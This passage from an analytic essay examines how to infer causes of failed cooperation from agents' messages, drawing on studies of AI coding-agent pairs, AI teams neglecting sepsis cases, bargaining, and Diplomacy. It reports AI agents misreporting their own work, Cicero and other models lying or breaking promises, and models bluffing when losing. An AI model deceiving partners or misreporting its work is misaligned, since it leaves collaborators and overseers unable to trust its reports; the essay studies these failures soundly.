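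The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit and in what order. To avoid a merge conflict, Agent 2 put both settings in its own version. It reported that "case_sensitive" was set to True, while Agent 1's code set it to False. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed.

It is unclear whether Agent 1 told Agent 2 the correct default. Khatua and colleagues write in one place that Agent 1 stated it but never got Agent 2 to confirm it, and in another that the agents never discussed the default at all. If Agent 1 did tell Agent 2, then Agent 2 misapplied a clear instruction; otherwise, the agents had no plan for the default. Either way, Agent 2's report contained the wrong value, so Agent 1 had a chance to object.

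The agents' instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to specify exact files and line numbers, but didn't tell them to agree on values or behaviour. The researchers added these instructions because earlier agents had sent vague messages. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but an agent that spends ten messages on line numbers is also doing what its instructions emphasise.

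### From symptoms to causes

Khatua and colleagues developed a list of symptoms by reading transcripts, then had GPT-5 label the failed runs of all five models:

| Symptom | What happened | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents built the same thing | 33.2 |
| Divergent architecture | Their designs were incompatible | 29.7 |
| Repetition | Status messages added little new information | 14.7 |
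| Unresponsiveness | A direct question or request got no answer | 8.7 |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reported something its partner could not check | 4.3 |
| Broken commitment | An agent reported a promised change as done, but it was missing | 3.7 |
| Dependency access | Nobody warned that parts of the merged program might fail to load together | 1.7 |
| Placeholder misuse | An agent did not use the agreed place for joining their code | 1.5 |
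| Parameter flow | One agent worked with an outdated version of a function | 1.3 |
| Timing dependency | They agreed on an order of steps, but the merged program did not follow it | 1.1 |

These shares add up to about 100% with no row for ordinary programming failures, so they don't show what proportion of all failures involved coordination.

The researchers then read 50 failures themselves and assigned each a cause. They attributed 42% to expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly described its work but the other acted as if that work did not exist. In one run, agent A said that it would call a function its partner was adding, and agent B said exactly where it would add its code. The plan was clear but misapplied, and the merge failed because A's edits did not allow for B's.

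Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to put a check at the start of a function and later marked the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged program. The remaining 26% were failures of communication. In one, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply, so the two never made a plan.

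With only 50 cases, these shares are rough. The 95% intervals are about 29–56% for expectation and 21–46% for commitment, so either could be the more common cause. Khatua and colleagues link failures of commitment to two symptoms, unverifiable claims and broken commitments, but together these make up only 8% of the labels, well below commitment's share of the causes. Perhaps the 50 runs were unusual, or failures of commitment often appeared as other symptoms, such as incompatible designs.

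To check the automated labels, human experts labelled 50 randomly chosen runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48 of them (96%). Luck explains little of this agreement, since kappa would be about 0.95 if the labels were as common in the sample as in the whole dataset. But a sample of 50 would contain only about four cases of unverifiable claims or broken commitments, too few to show much about how well GPT-5 recognises them. The check covered only the symptoms, so it provides no evidence that a second group of experts would have assigned the same causes.

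### What the coding rules left out

Coders could label a run as a coordination failure only if they found explicit evidence in the conversation. If the only evidence was in the code or an error message, they treated the run as an ordinary programming failure. This rule keeps coders from blaming coordination for every bug, but it can also make them miss coordination failures between agents that say little. It is unclear how strictly the coders applied the rule. In the published example of a dependency problem, the agents had sent no messages, so the coders must have treated silence as evidence.

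A second limitation is that the list of causes has no category for deliberate non-cooperation. Khatua and colleagues assumed that the agents shared a goal because the features were compatible and the benchmark rewarded only joint success. But the instructions gave each agent its own feature and told it to avoid merge conflicts, without mentioning that a pair would fail unless both features worked. An agent that cared only about its own feature could have followed most of these instructions. If it broke a promise to its partner, the coders would have recorded a failure of commitment.

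One exchange looks at first like such a case. An agent warned its partner not to add its section of code, because this would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the code that the first agent was writing. The partner's version contained a mistake and replaced the correct one, so the first agent's feature failed its tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the study, says that the partner disregarded the warning and that a human colleague would take this as an insult.

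The partner may also have copied the other agent's code in order to cooperate, since Git reports no merge conflict if both sides make exactly the same change. Agent 2 had included both settings for that reason in the grouping task. The partner also had nothing obvious to gain from breaking the other feature. This makes a conflict between the agents less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models sometimes withhold help even when they would lose nothing by helping.

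A better test would be to secretly instruct one agent in some pairs to favour its own feature, and give the transcripts to coders who don't know which pairs these are. If the coders labelled those runs as work overlap or incompatible designs as often as they did the other runs, these labels couldn't be used to tell whether the agents had wanted to cooperate.

### Flawed tasks and newer models

Some of the failures came from flaws in the tasks rather than from a breakdown in cooperation. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because the tests required something that the instructions had left out, left unclear or contradicted. In nine tasks, a setting was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the tests. In another, one feature's description required a saved file to stay read-only, while the other's required it to be writable. The agents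 could not have satisfied both descriptions however well they coordinated, but a coder might easily have blamed the failure on the agents' incompatible designs.

Some of the excluded tasks were solvable, since single agents passed 51 and pairs passed 52 in later runs with GPT-5.5. Du and colleagues also stood to gain from the exclusions, because their own system compared better with its rivals afterward. But pairs still did worse than single agents on the remaining 469 tasks, succeeding 59.1% of the time compared with 66.3%, so the flawed tasks do not explain the gap.

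Across all 652 tasks, single GPT-5.5 agents scored 55.5% and pairs scored 50.5%. With GPT-5, the gap was about 20 percentage points. The GPT-5.5 pairs could share code through Git as they worked, so the gap may have narrowed because of the newer model, the shared code or both. GPT-5.5 teams with a leader scored 61.8%, higher than single agents.

Sharing code created a new problem. A report by the benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), gives a 32% rate of identical patches (sets of edits) for pairs that used Git. In those cases, the agents had coordinated their files by copying each other's work, but the code they both submitted implemented only one of the two features.

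Newer models can still do worse in pairs than alone. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 tasks alone and 13 as an ordinary pair. Du and colleagues then gave the pairs a shared procedure for reviewing and testing each other's changes, along with software that could enforce rules the agents had adopted. These pairs completed 28. This result is consistent with agents that were willing to cooperate but had lacked a good way to combine their work. But reviews and tests also catch programming mistakes, and enforced rules would restrain an unwilling agent too, so the improvement does not establish why the ordinary pairs did worse.

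Messages may help more in other kinds of work. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning by agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, reports that communication generally helped agents without a central coordinator but only partly made up for its absence. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. In an earlier test on 46 of the CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

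### When everyone leaves the problem to someone else

Larger teams can fail because nobody takes charge of a problem that several members could have solved. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same Claude model.

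The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a language model search the transcripts for five behaviours: testing the whole program on real data, noticing that patients were being missed, trying to fix this, deflecting (saying that someone else should fix it) and rationalising (arguing that no fix was necessary). An agent that noticed the harm but did not try to fix it, deflect or rationalise was a case of "silent passthrough". With Mythos Preview, teams tested less, found fewer problems and were less likely to fix the ones they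 found.

On average, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84% of it. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, they explained just 16%. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so even the 84% may not be a causal effect. They also gave the labelling model each run's outcome. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome may still have biased it towards finding neglect in runs that missed many patients.

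Diffusion of responsibility can have more than one cause. It is miscoordination if each agent would have checked the program had it known that nobody else would. It is not mainly a competence failure, because the same models tested and fixed their programs more often when they worked alone. The results of different remedies offer some support for miscoordination. Giving one coder responsibility for safety raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 points on average, but telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap. If the coders had not cared about safety, it is hard to see why naming one of them would work better than instructing them all. However, the chosen coder also had explicit permission to change anyone's code, which may have mattered as much as knowing whose job it was.

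The same pattern can also result from conflict. An agent might notice the danger but leave it to others because it would rather finish its own task, like a player who doesn't volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma. An agent that rationalises the harm may also care more about cost than its team-mates do. It is debatable whether the teams' results were breakdowns, because treating fewer patients saved money, and the goals of safety and low cost could not both be met. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard, but a team that missed more patients may have struck a different balance between the two goals.

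To choose between these explanations, the person classifying the messages would need to know who each agent thought was going to check the program. Deflection provides some evidence, because the agent names who it thinks should act, but silent passthrough provides almost none. The coder agents in the ordinary teams could not message each other directly, so their silence may result from how the researchers set up the team. When the researchers added a group chat, the share of cases caught rose by an average of 12.5 points, but the gain was large for Mythos Preview and absent for Opus 4.6.

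## What threats, concessions and false statements show

A threat shows that two agents disagree about something, because the agent making it wants something its partner would not otherwise give. That disagreement need not be the reason their cooperation failed. If a threat works, the agent never has to carry it out, and both sides may end up with a deal they prefer to none. Agents also use threats to protect cooperation. GPT-5.2 did this in nearly every pre-game chat in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, so the presence of a threat can't do much to distinguish the pairs that later failed from those that succeeded.

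Even when a speaker carries out a threat, cooperation may have broken down because the listener mistakenly doubted the threat. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless a customer pays 10 more. A stoppage would cost the customer 40 and the supplier 15. The customer does better by paying if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the supplier means it, because 0.25 × 40 = 10. A customer who puts the chance at 20% expects refusal to cost 8, so it refuses. If the supplier meant it, the customer loses 40 instead of 10, and the supplier loses 15 instead of gaining 10.

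The customer and supplier disagreed about the price, which is a conflict of interest, but the deliveries stopped because the customer misjudged the supplier's resolve. "You're bluffing" in the customer's last message would support this explanation, and "I'd rather close than pay" would count against it, although a customer might write either sentence just to bargain.

### The trucking game

The best-known experiment on threats is Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss's *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). Two players each ran a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earned 60 imaginary cents per trip minus one cent for every second it took. The shortest route included a one-lane stretch, so one truck had to wait for the other. A player could take a longer road instead, but would lose about 10 cents on the trip.

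In some pairs, Acme had a gate across the main road. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes how Acme could close the gate to make Bolt back up, then reopen it and drive on. In other pairs, both players had gates or neither did. Sixteen pairs played each version, and over 20 trips they earned, in cents:

| Version | Acme | Bolt | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 122 | 81 | 203 |
| Only Acme has a gate | −119 | −287 | −406 |
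| Both have gates | −407 | −469 | −875 |

Pairs with two gates lost more than twice the 400 or so cents they would have lost by taking the long road every time. Bolt also lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both did, and PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* points out that both players were better off if just one of them could threaten than if both could.

These results are weaker evidence about threatening messages than they may appear. The players could not talk, and closing a gate harms the other player immediately, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a threat from the effect of the punishment. In *Threats and the Development of Coordination* (1966), Shomer, Davis and Kelley changed the game so that players could signal a threat without carrying it out. The ability to threaten then did not do the damage that Deutsch and Krauss had found, and some pairs used the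 signals to coordinate taking turns.

The money was another problem, since Philip Gallo reported in 1966 that pairs with gates did much better when they played for real money. Players with nothing at stake may have cared more about beating their partner than about earning. That would still be conflict, but of a kind that can't be seen in the payoffs.

In *Studies of Interpersonal Bargaining* (1962), Deutsch and Krauss also tested whether talking would help by letting players speak over an intercom. Most said little and earned no more than players who could not speak. Requiring players to speak on every trip helped when one player had a gate but not when both did. *The Face of Bargaining*, which describes the same line of experiments, likewise concludes that players could maximise their payoffs only when neither could threaten the other.

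An agent can also get a deal with a threat and still bargain badly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that negotiate for a client. One agent offered to settle a dispute for $165, then added that its client would file a formal complaint unless she got at least $145. The other side paid $145. A coder would record a threat followed by agreement, but the agent had revealed its client's minimum in making the threat, and she got no more than that.

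When an institution stonewalled in the benchmark's episodes, the agents escalated 56% of the time. A coder who saw only the escalation might blame the agent, even though the institution had stonewalled first.

### Deadlock with and without a possible deal

A series of concessions that ends without agreement raises a different problem, because there may have been nothing to agree on. Each side has a reservation value, the worst price it would accept. Suppose a seller and a buyer make these offers before time runs out:

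| Round | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 44 | 42 |
| 2 | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| 3 | 74 | 56 | 18 |
| 4 | 72 | 58 | 14 |

If the seller would have accepted 60 and the buyer would have paid 70, they missed a deal, because any price between those figures would have left both better off. If the seller needed at least 70 and the buyer could pay no more than 60, the deadlock isn't a breakdown in cooperation, because no price was acceptable to both.

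The offers fit both cases. Each concession is half the size of the previous one, and if this continued forever, the seller would approach 70 and the buyer 60. Those could be their real limits, in which case no deal existed, but a bargainer who wants to seem close to its limit would also make smaller and smaller concessions. To tell the two cases apart, the coder needs the reservation values, which experimenters usually assign and which an AI agent's private instructions may contain.

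Knowing that both sides could have accepted some price doesn't explain why they failed to agree. Each side may have mistaken the other's last offer for its limit, when both would have accepted 65. An agent may have forgotten that it was allowed to go lower. Or one side may have knowingly risked the deal to get a better price. For example, suppose the seller's limit is 60, it thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 70 or 100, and it can make one final demand. Asking for 70 guarantees a gain of 10. Asking for 100 gains 40 half the time, or 20 on average, so the seller asks for 100 and loses every deal with a buyer whose limit is 70.

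That seller didn't misunderstand anything or make an error. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyers and sellers have private price limits whose possible ranges overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Some deals therefore fail because each side has private information and wants a larger share.

AI agents sometimes concede for reasons that have little to do with their limits. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and language models bargained over a price when the seller's limit was $225,000 and the midpoint of the possible deals was $230,000. People consistently settled at the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted to $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, and several models playing the seller disclosed their limit early, against instructions. A seller that discloses its limit looks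 generous in a coded transcript, but it has failed at its task. The buyer and seller together lost nothing, because a deal at $225,000 divides the same total gain differently.

When a deal covers several issues, concessions can reduce its total value to the two sides unless each side gives up what it values little in return for what it values a lot. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models described their partner's preferences accurately but often conceded without gaining on the issues they themselves valued. Requiring them to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A coder could therefore find a well-formed trade in every message of a negotiation that ended in a poor deal.

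Delay is a smaller kind of loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes supply-chain bargaining in which agents typically settled on the efficient quantity but took two rounds instead of the one that ideally rational bargainers would have needed. In its example of two copies of Gemini-3-Pro bargaining, each round of delay cut the value of a deal by 10%.

### Two good outcomes, shared unequally

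Sometimes both sides know that a deal is possible but fail to reach one because they want different deals. Suppose two agents must use the same file format. Format A is worth 3 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and format B is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. If they choose different formats, both get 0. This happens if each agent writes that it will use its favourite and then does so.

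Each agent insisted to get the larger share, but would have given way if it had known that the other would not, because the payoff of 1 for giving way is better than the 0 from a breakdown. The breakdown is therefore both conflict and miscoordination, and changing either the agents' preferences or their beliefs would have prevented it.

If the other agent gives way with probability *q*, insisting earns 3*q* on average and giving way earns 1 − *q*, so insisting is better whenever *q* is above 1/4. If both choices earn each agent the same on average, each insists three quarters of the time. Both then insist in 9/16 of games (56%), and both give way in another 1/16 (6%), which is pure miscoordination caused by two concessions. Each earns 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it could get by giving way to a partner who was sure to insist.

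A blunt announcement can help two players coordinate. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross gave people a game with the same 3-to-1 payoffs. Pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 95% when one player could announce a choice, and 55% when both could announce at once. A coder may label "I'm choosing A whatever you do" as aggression even when only one player can speak and the message helps the pair agree.

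### Sorting false statements

Suppose a warehouse agent tells a buyer that 40 units are in stock when there are none. Whether this was deception depends on what the agent knew and, to a lesser degree, on whether it gained:

| | Speaker gained by being believed | Speaker did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the truth | Probably deception | A lie with another motive, or a slip |
| Did not know the truth | A convenient error, or a failure to check | Stale information, fabrication or another honest error |

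If the agent had just read a stock level of 0 and earned a commission on the sale, deception is the likely explanation. If it had read 40 at nine o'clock and other buyers had bought them all by ten, its information was stale. If it had never looked up the stock, it fabricated the number. Language models do this because they can produce a plausible figure as easily as a correct one. In that case the agent had no belief about the stock to misrepresent, although it implied that it had checked. The wrong default setting that one CooperBench agent reported to its partner probably belongs in the bottom right of the table, since neither agent stood to gain from it.

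To use the table, a coder needs a time-stamped record of everything the speaker received before sending the message, including error notices and failed searches. If the speaker is a language model, the coder should also check that the information was still in the text the model could read when it wrote the message, because early results may be dropped from a long conversation. The payoffs show whether the speaker stood to gain. An agent that could have checked but chose not to doesn't fit neatly into any row, and a log of the available tools helps identify such cases.

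Whether a speaker gains from a statement is, on its own, an unreliable sign of deception. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* cites experiments in which people told lies that cost them money, apparently to avoid seeming dishonest. It also cites work on people who tried to deceive by telling the truth, because they expected the listener not to believe it. A coder who looked only for false statements would miss this kind of deception.

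### Players who labelled their own lies

Labels that speakers give their own messages when sending them record intent more directly. Denis Peskov and colleagues collected such labels in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), using the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete to control 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret, and reveal them all at once. No agreement is binding, but players can order their units to support each other's attacks, so most need allies.

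Players marked each message as truthful or deceptive when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Senders labelled about 5% of more than 17,000 messages as lies, and recipients missed most of those. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) quotes one lie in which a player offered to withdraw its units if the other player left Serbia. The sender's label shows that the offer was insincere from the start, which a log of moves could not show.

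Sorting lies by their wording loses much of this information. *Should I Trust You?* categorizes each lie by keywords, such as "sorry" or "busy" for a false excuse, and gives priority to words about moves. A false apology that mentions an attack therefore counts as a deceptive move.

Players may disagree about whether a misleading hint is a lie, and having to label every message may make them think harder about lying. The low rate also can't be generalized to other settings, because Diplomacy players expect lies and only one of them can win outright. A lie in Diplomacy is usually a sign of conflict, but the game makes conflict likely even before players send any messages.

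### Language before a betrayal

A partner's tone gives only faint clues to betrayal. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online Diplomacy games with about 145,000 messages. They identified established friendships in which the players had supported each other, and compared those that ended in betrayal with similar ones that lasted. Future betrayers wrote more positively and somewhat more politely than their victims, and talked less about future plans.

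A program using these clues correctly predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. If it was equally accurate on both kinds of friendship, its warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 (0.57 / 0.43). Niculae and colleagues estimate a 35% chance that a two-season friendship ends. A warning would raise that to about 42%, which hardly justifies attacking an ally first.

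Shortly before the attack, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while their victims made more requests. Niculae and colleagues suggest that impolite requests may lower the value of a friendship and hasten its end. If so, the tone of the messages would be partly a cause of the breakdown, not just a sign that one player was secretly planning it.

The researchers identified betrayals from moves, so they had to decide which moves were hostile. They excluded cases where two players tried to enter the same empty territory, because allies sometimes do this to keep it empty. Even a clear attack may come from a mistaken fear. One victim guessed that a third player had alarmed the attacker by pointing to the victim's growth, and wrote that it would have supported the attacker in most of the western centres if the attacker had raised its concerns. Victims have an obvious reason to write such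 things afterwards, but if this one was sincere, a conversation could have prevented the betrayal.

### Promises on a television show

Many statements fall between a plain promise and no promise. *Malleable Lies* (2019), by Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder, studies the British game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share a jackpot that averages more than $20,000. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

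The researchers expected contestants who planned to steal to prefer statements they could later defend as true. "I came here to split" is easier to defend than "I will split", because the speaker may have changed their mind. In the earlier version of the study in Turmunkh's *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), which covers 564 contestants in 282 episodes, the results were:

| Statement | Contestants who used it (%) | Of these, chose split (%) | Effect on chance of splitting (points) |
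|---|---|---|---|
| "I will split" | 37 | 66 | +22 |
| "I came here to split" | 56 | 58 | +12 |
| "I will split if you split" | 7 | 59 | +5 |
| "I want us to split" | 32 | 48 | −3 |

The last column adjusts for the contestant's other statements, background and stakes. The last two effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Contestants who made none of these statements split 32% of the time.

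An earlier study of the show by van den Assem, van Dolder and Richard Thaler found that 53% of contestants split. Against that baseline, saying "I will split" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of splitting. Making no such statement has a ratio of about 2.4 in favour of stealing, so leaving out the promise is stronger evidence of what a contestant will do than making it.

Not every result fits the theory. Statements like "It is not in my nature to steal" don't commit the speaker to anything, but they raised the chance of splitting by 24 percentage points, about as much as a plain promise. This estimate is rough because only 27 contestants made one. Saying "You can trust me" made no difference.

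A broken promise on *Golden Balls* is unusually good evidence of conflict. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to defect might defect to limit its losses. On *Golden Balls*, a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so expecting a steal is no financial reason to steal, although the contestant may still want to stop the opponent from winning. Contestants were no more likely to split when their opponent had promised to split.

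One of the episodes that Turmunkh left out didn't fit the categories. A contestant called Nick announced that he would steal, and promised to share the £13,600 jackpot afterwards if his opponent, Ibrahim, split. According to Priceonomics' *How do you convince someone you're honest?*, both men split and each took home £6,800. *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"* (Brams and Mor, 2019) analyses why the lie worked. If Ibrahim believed Nick, he would certainly get nothing by stealing but might get half by splitting. The table of false statements would class Nick's statement as probable deception, because he knew it was false and gained from it, but the lie produced the best outcome for the pair.

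### Language models in Diplomacy

Meta's Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy at human level in 2022, shows how hard it is to assign intent to an AI agent. A developer posting as MetaAI_Official said that Cicero did not intentionally lie, but did not always do what it had discussed because it could change its mind about its moves. *AI Deception* (2023), by Peter Park and colleagues, disputes this with a case from Cicero's messages. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England, promised England protection, and then told Germany that England trusted France. A change of mind doesn't explain a promise that contradicts a plan the speaker has already shared with someone else. Messages to third parties can therefore be better evidence of intent than the broken promise itself.

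Later studies let general-purpose models play. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had one copy of GPT-4o find the promises a model made and another judge whether its next orders kept them. Across eight games per model, average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The rates by type of promise, in per cent, were:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
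|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict their freedom, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must write a correct order. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. Some of the "betrayals" were therefore probably mistakes, though too few orders were rejected to explain betrayal rates of 66–76%.

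Defence promises, which were mostly agreements not to attack, are better evidence of motive because a player usually has to do something to break one. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of them and Gemini-2.5-Flash 18.9%. Kimi-K2 also made more promises of joint attacks, which all the models often broke, but this explains little of its higher overall rate of broken promises, which would still have been about 48% with Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix of promises. The coding was only moderately reliable. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of 50 messages, with a kappa of 0.5.

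In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet coded 1,864 messages from games between models and classed more than 98% as matching the sender's stated objectives. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the measure compares messages with goals, whereas Duffy and colleagues compared them with moves. A false promise to a neighbour can match the sender's objectives if the sender aims to take that neighbour's territory.

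Other coding schemes leave out the message types that matter most for finding a cause. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) coded eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and apologies, but not threats or lies. Three experts reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.678 on 128 messages, and a small Qwen model given instructions and examples matched them better than paid crowd workers did. In human games, all eight tactics correlated with gaining territory (0.13 to 0.24). Each tactic also correlated strongly with how much a player wrote, so the codes may partly measure talkativeness.

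### Bluffs by a losing player

*Age of LLM* (2026) covers 1,804 messages from a two-player war game in which each model sees only part of the map. MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro bluffed in roughly half of their messages near the end of games they were losing, while Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max almost never did. Nobody had told the models to bluff, and *Age of LLM* calls the bluffing genuine deception.

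Some of these messages may have been honest mistakes. A model that can't see its opponent's army may not have enough information to tell that it is losing, so "you can't stop me now" might be sincere. But the model can see its own forces, so a claim to have units that its screen did not show would be much harder to explain as a mistake. Telling the two kinds of claim apart requires a record of what the model could see on the turn it wrote each message.

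## How coded messages are linked to outcomes

Once coders have labelled the messages, an analyst can compare how interactions with and without a given label turned out. The trust game run by Charness and Dufwenberg is the classic example. Player B could write anything to player A, who then decided whether to trust B. Without knowing A's decision, B chose whether to roll the die, which would probably pay A, or to keep the larger sum. In a second version of the game, each player got $7 rather than $5 if A refused to trust. The percentages of B players who rolled were:

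| | $5 version | $7 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without messages | 44 | 25 |
| Sessions in which B could write | 67 | 49 |
| B players who promised to roll | 75 | 83 |
| B players who wrote something else or nothing | 56 | 16 |

The researchers decided which sessions had messages, so the rise of 22 to 24 points between the first two rows is good evidence that the chance to write made B players more cooperative. The last two rows compare people who chose to promise with people who chose not to. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the gap between them could exist even if promising changed nobody's behaviour.

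Talk alone did not help. In the $5 version, when A could write to B instead, 39% of B players rolled, slightly fewer than with no messages. A wish to impress the experimenters does not seem to explain the results either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove any concern about what an outside observer would think. The rerun's data were statistically indistinguishable from the original data.

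### Who chooses to speak

Some B players probably meant to roll before they wrote anything, and so found it easy to promise. The sessions without messages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Assume that the chance to write changed nothing for the B players who did not promise. In the $7 version, they made up 51% of the players who could write, and 16% of them rolled. When nobody could write, 25% of all B players rolled. Those who promised would therefore have rolled about a third of the time without messages:

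(25% − 0.51 × 16%) / 0.49 ≈ 34%

They actually rolled 83% of the time. About 18 points of the 67-point gap between the two groups would then come from differences between the people, and 49 from the effect of writing.

For the $5 version, the same calculation gives the odd result that players who promised would have rolled only 36% of the time without messages, compared with 56% for those who did not promise. The assumption is probably wrong, and writing anything at all probably made some players more cooperative, although it may be that the less trustworthy players made the promises. The groups are also small enough (18 to 45 players) for chance to matter. Ismayilov and Potters found that trustworthiness did not fall when they banned promises, which suggests a larger role for selection than either calculation does.

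Promises are useful for prediction even if selection explains their link to cooperation, since a B who promises is still more likely to cooperate. Selection matters for preventing breakdowns, because if promises only indicate which agents were already going to cooperate, requiring every agent to make one will achieve nothing.

Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that B feels guiltier about taking the money if B believes that A expects a roll, and that a promise strengthens this belief. B players who rolled did make higher guesses about A's expectations. But those who promised guessed only 8 percentage points higher on average than those who did not (63% against 55%), while their rate of rolling was 46 points higher. The researchers also asked for the guesses after the players had chosen, and they acknowledge that a player who has decided to roll may assume that others expected it. Vanberg concluded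 from the partner-switching experiment that expectations could not account for the effect of promises.

The opposite problem arises when nearly everyone speaks in the same way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anwar and Georgalos, a single chat before play raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. Yet people and AI agents who made a promise in the chat cooperated in the next round only 2.6 percentage points more often than those who chatted without making one. Because 94% of all speakers cooperated in that round, there was little variation for the labels to predict. An analyst with only the chat transcripts would have missed most of the benefit of talking. Part of the rise may come from differences between students, since the sessions with this chat took place in Lancaster and those without chat in Birmingham.

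Selection can also obscure whose behavior a statistic describes. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The figure for threats comes from the sessions with a chat before every round, where their published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats. Only 108 of the threats came after the partner had defected, and at most 14 of those could have come from humans, so the result is mainly about the AI.

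The researchers looked at threats made just after a defection and checked whether the speaker defected in the next round. The result is also weak evidence of bluffing, because a speaker who wrote "I'll cooperate now, but if you defect again, so will I" and then cooperated would count as having failed to carry out a threat, although it did what it said it would.

### Messages that are symptoms of trouble

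In the same sessions, speakers who offered to forgive or repair the relationship cooperated in the next decision 58.3% of the time, 30.7 percentage points less than speakers who made no such offer. People and AI agents make these offers when cooperation has already broken down, so the difference does not show that the offers damage cooperation.

An invented example shows how misleading the raw comparison can be. Suppose 800 decisions follow a round in which both players cooperated. None of these decisions come with talk of repair, and players cooperate again in 90% of them. Another 200 decisions follow a defection. In 100 of these, the speaker offers to repair the relationship and then cooperates 55% of the time. In the other 100, the speaker makes no offer and cooperates 40% of the time.

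| | Offer of repair | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperation | – | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| After a defection | 55 of 100 (55%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All decisions | 55 of 100 (55%) | 760 of 900 (84%) |

Offers of repair are associated with 15 points more cooperation after a defection, but with 29 points less overall. Anwar and Georgalos describe their figures as associations rather than effects. To find out whether offers of repair help, an analyst would have to compare them with silence or other messages after similar defections. Even then, any difference might arise because the speakers who offer repair are more forgiving.

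Doubts about trust are probably symptoms of the breakdown too, since a player who has just been cheated has a reason both to raise them and to defect. Messages about whether a partner was reliable were associated with 13.5 points less cooperation in chats with AI and 19.5 points less in chats between people, although the chats between people included only 21 such messages.

This problem is smaller in the trust game, because B wrote before either player had made a move. In longer interactions, coders can reduce it by recording when each message was sent and what had gone wrong by then. If the first complaint comes after the first missed delivery, it can't have caused that delivery to fail.

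### Messages that the partner ignored

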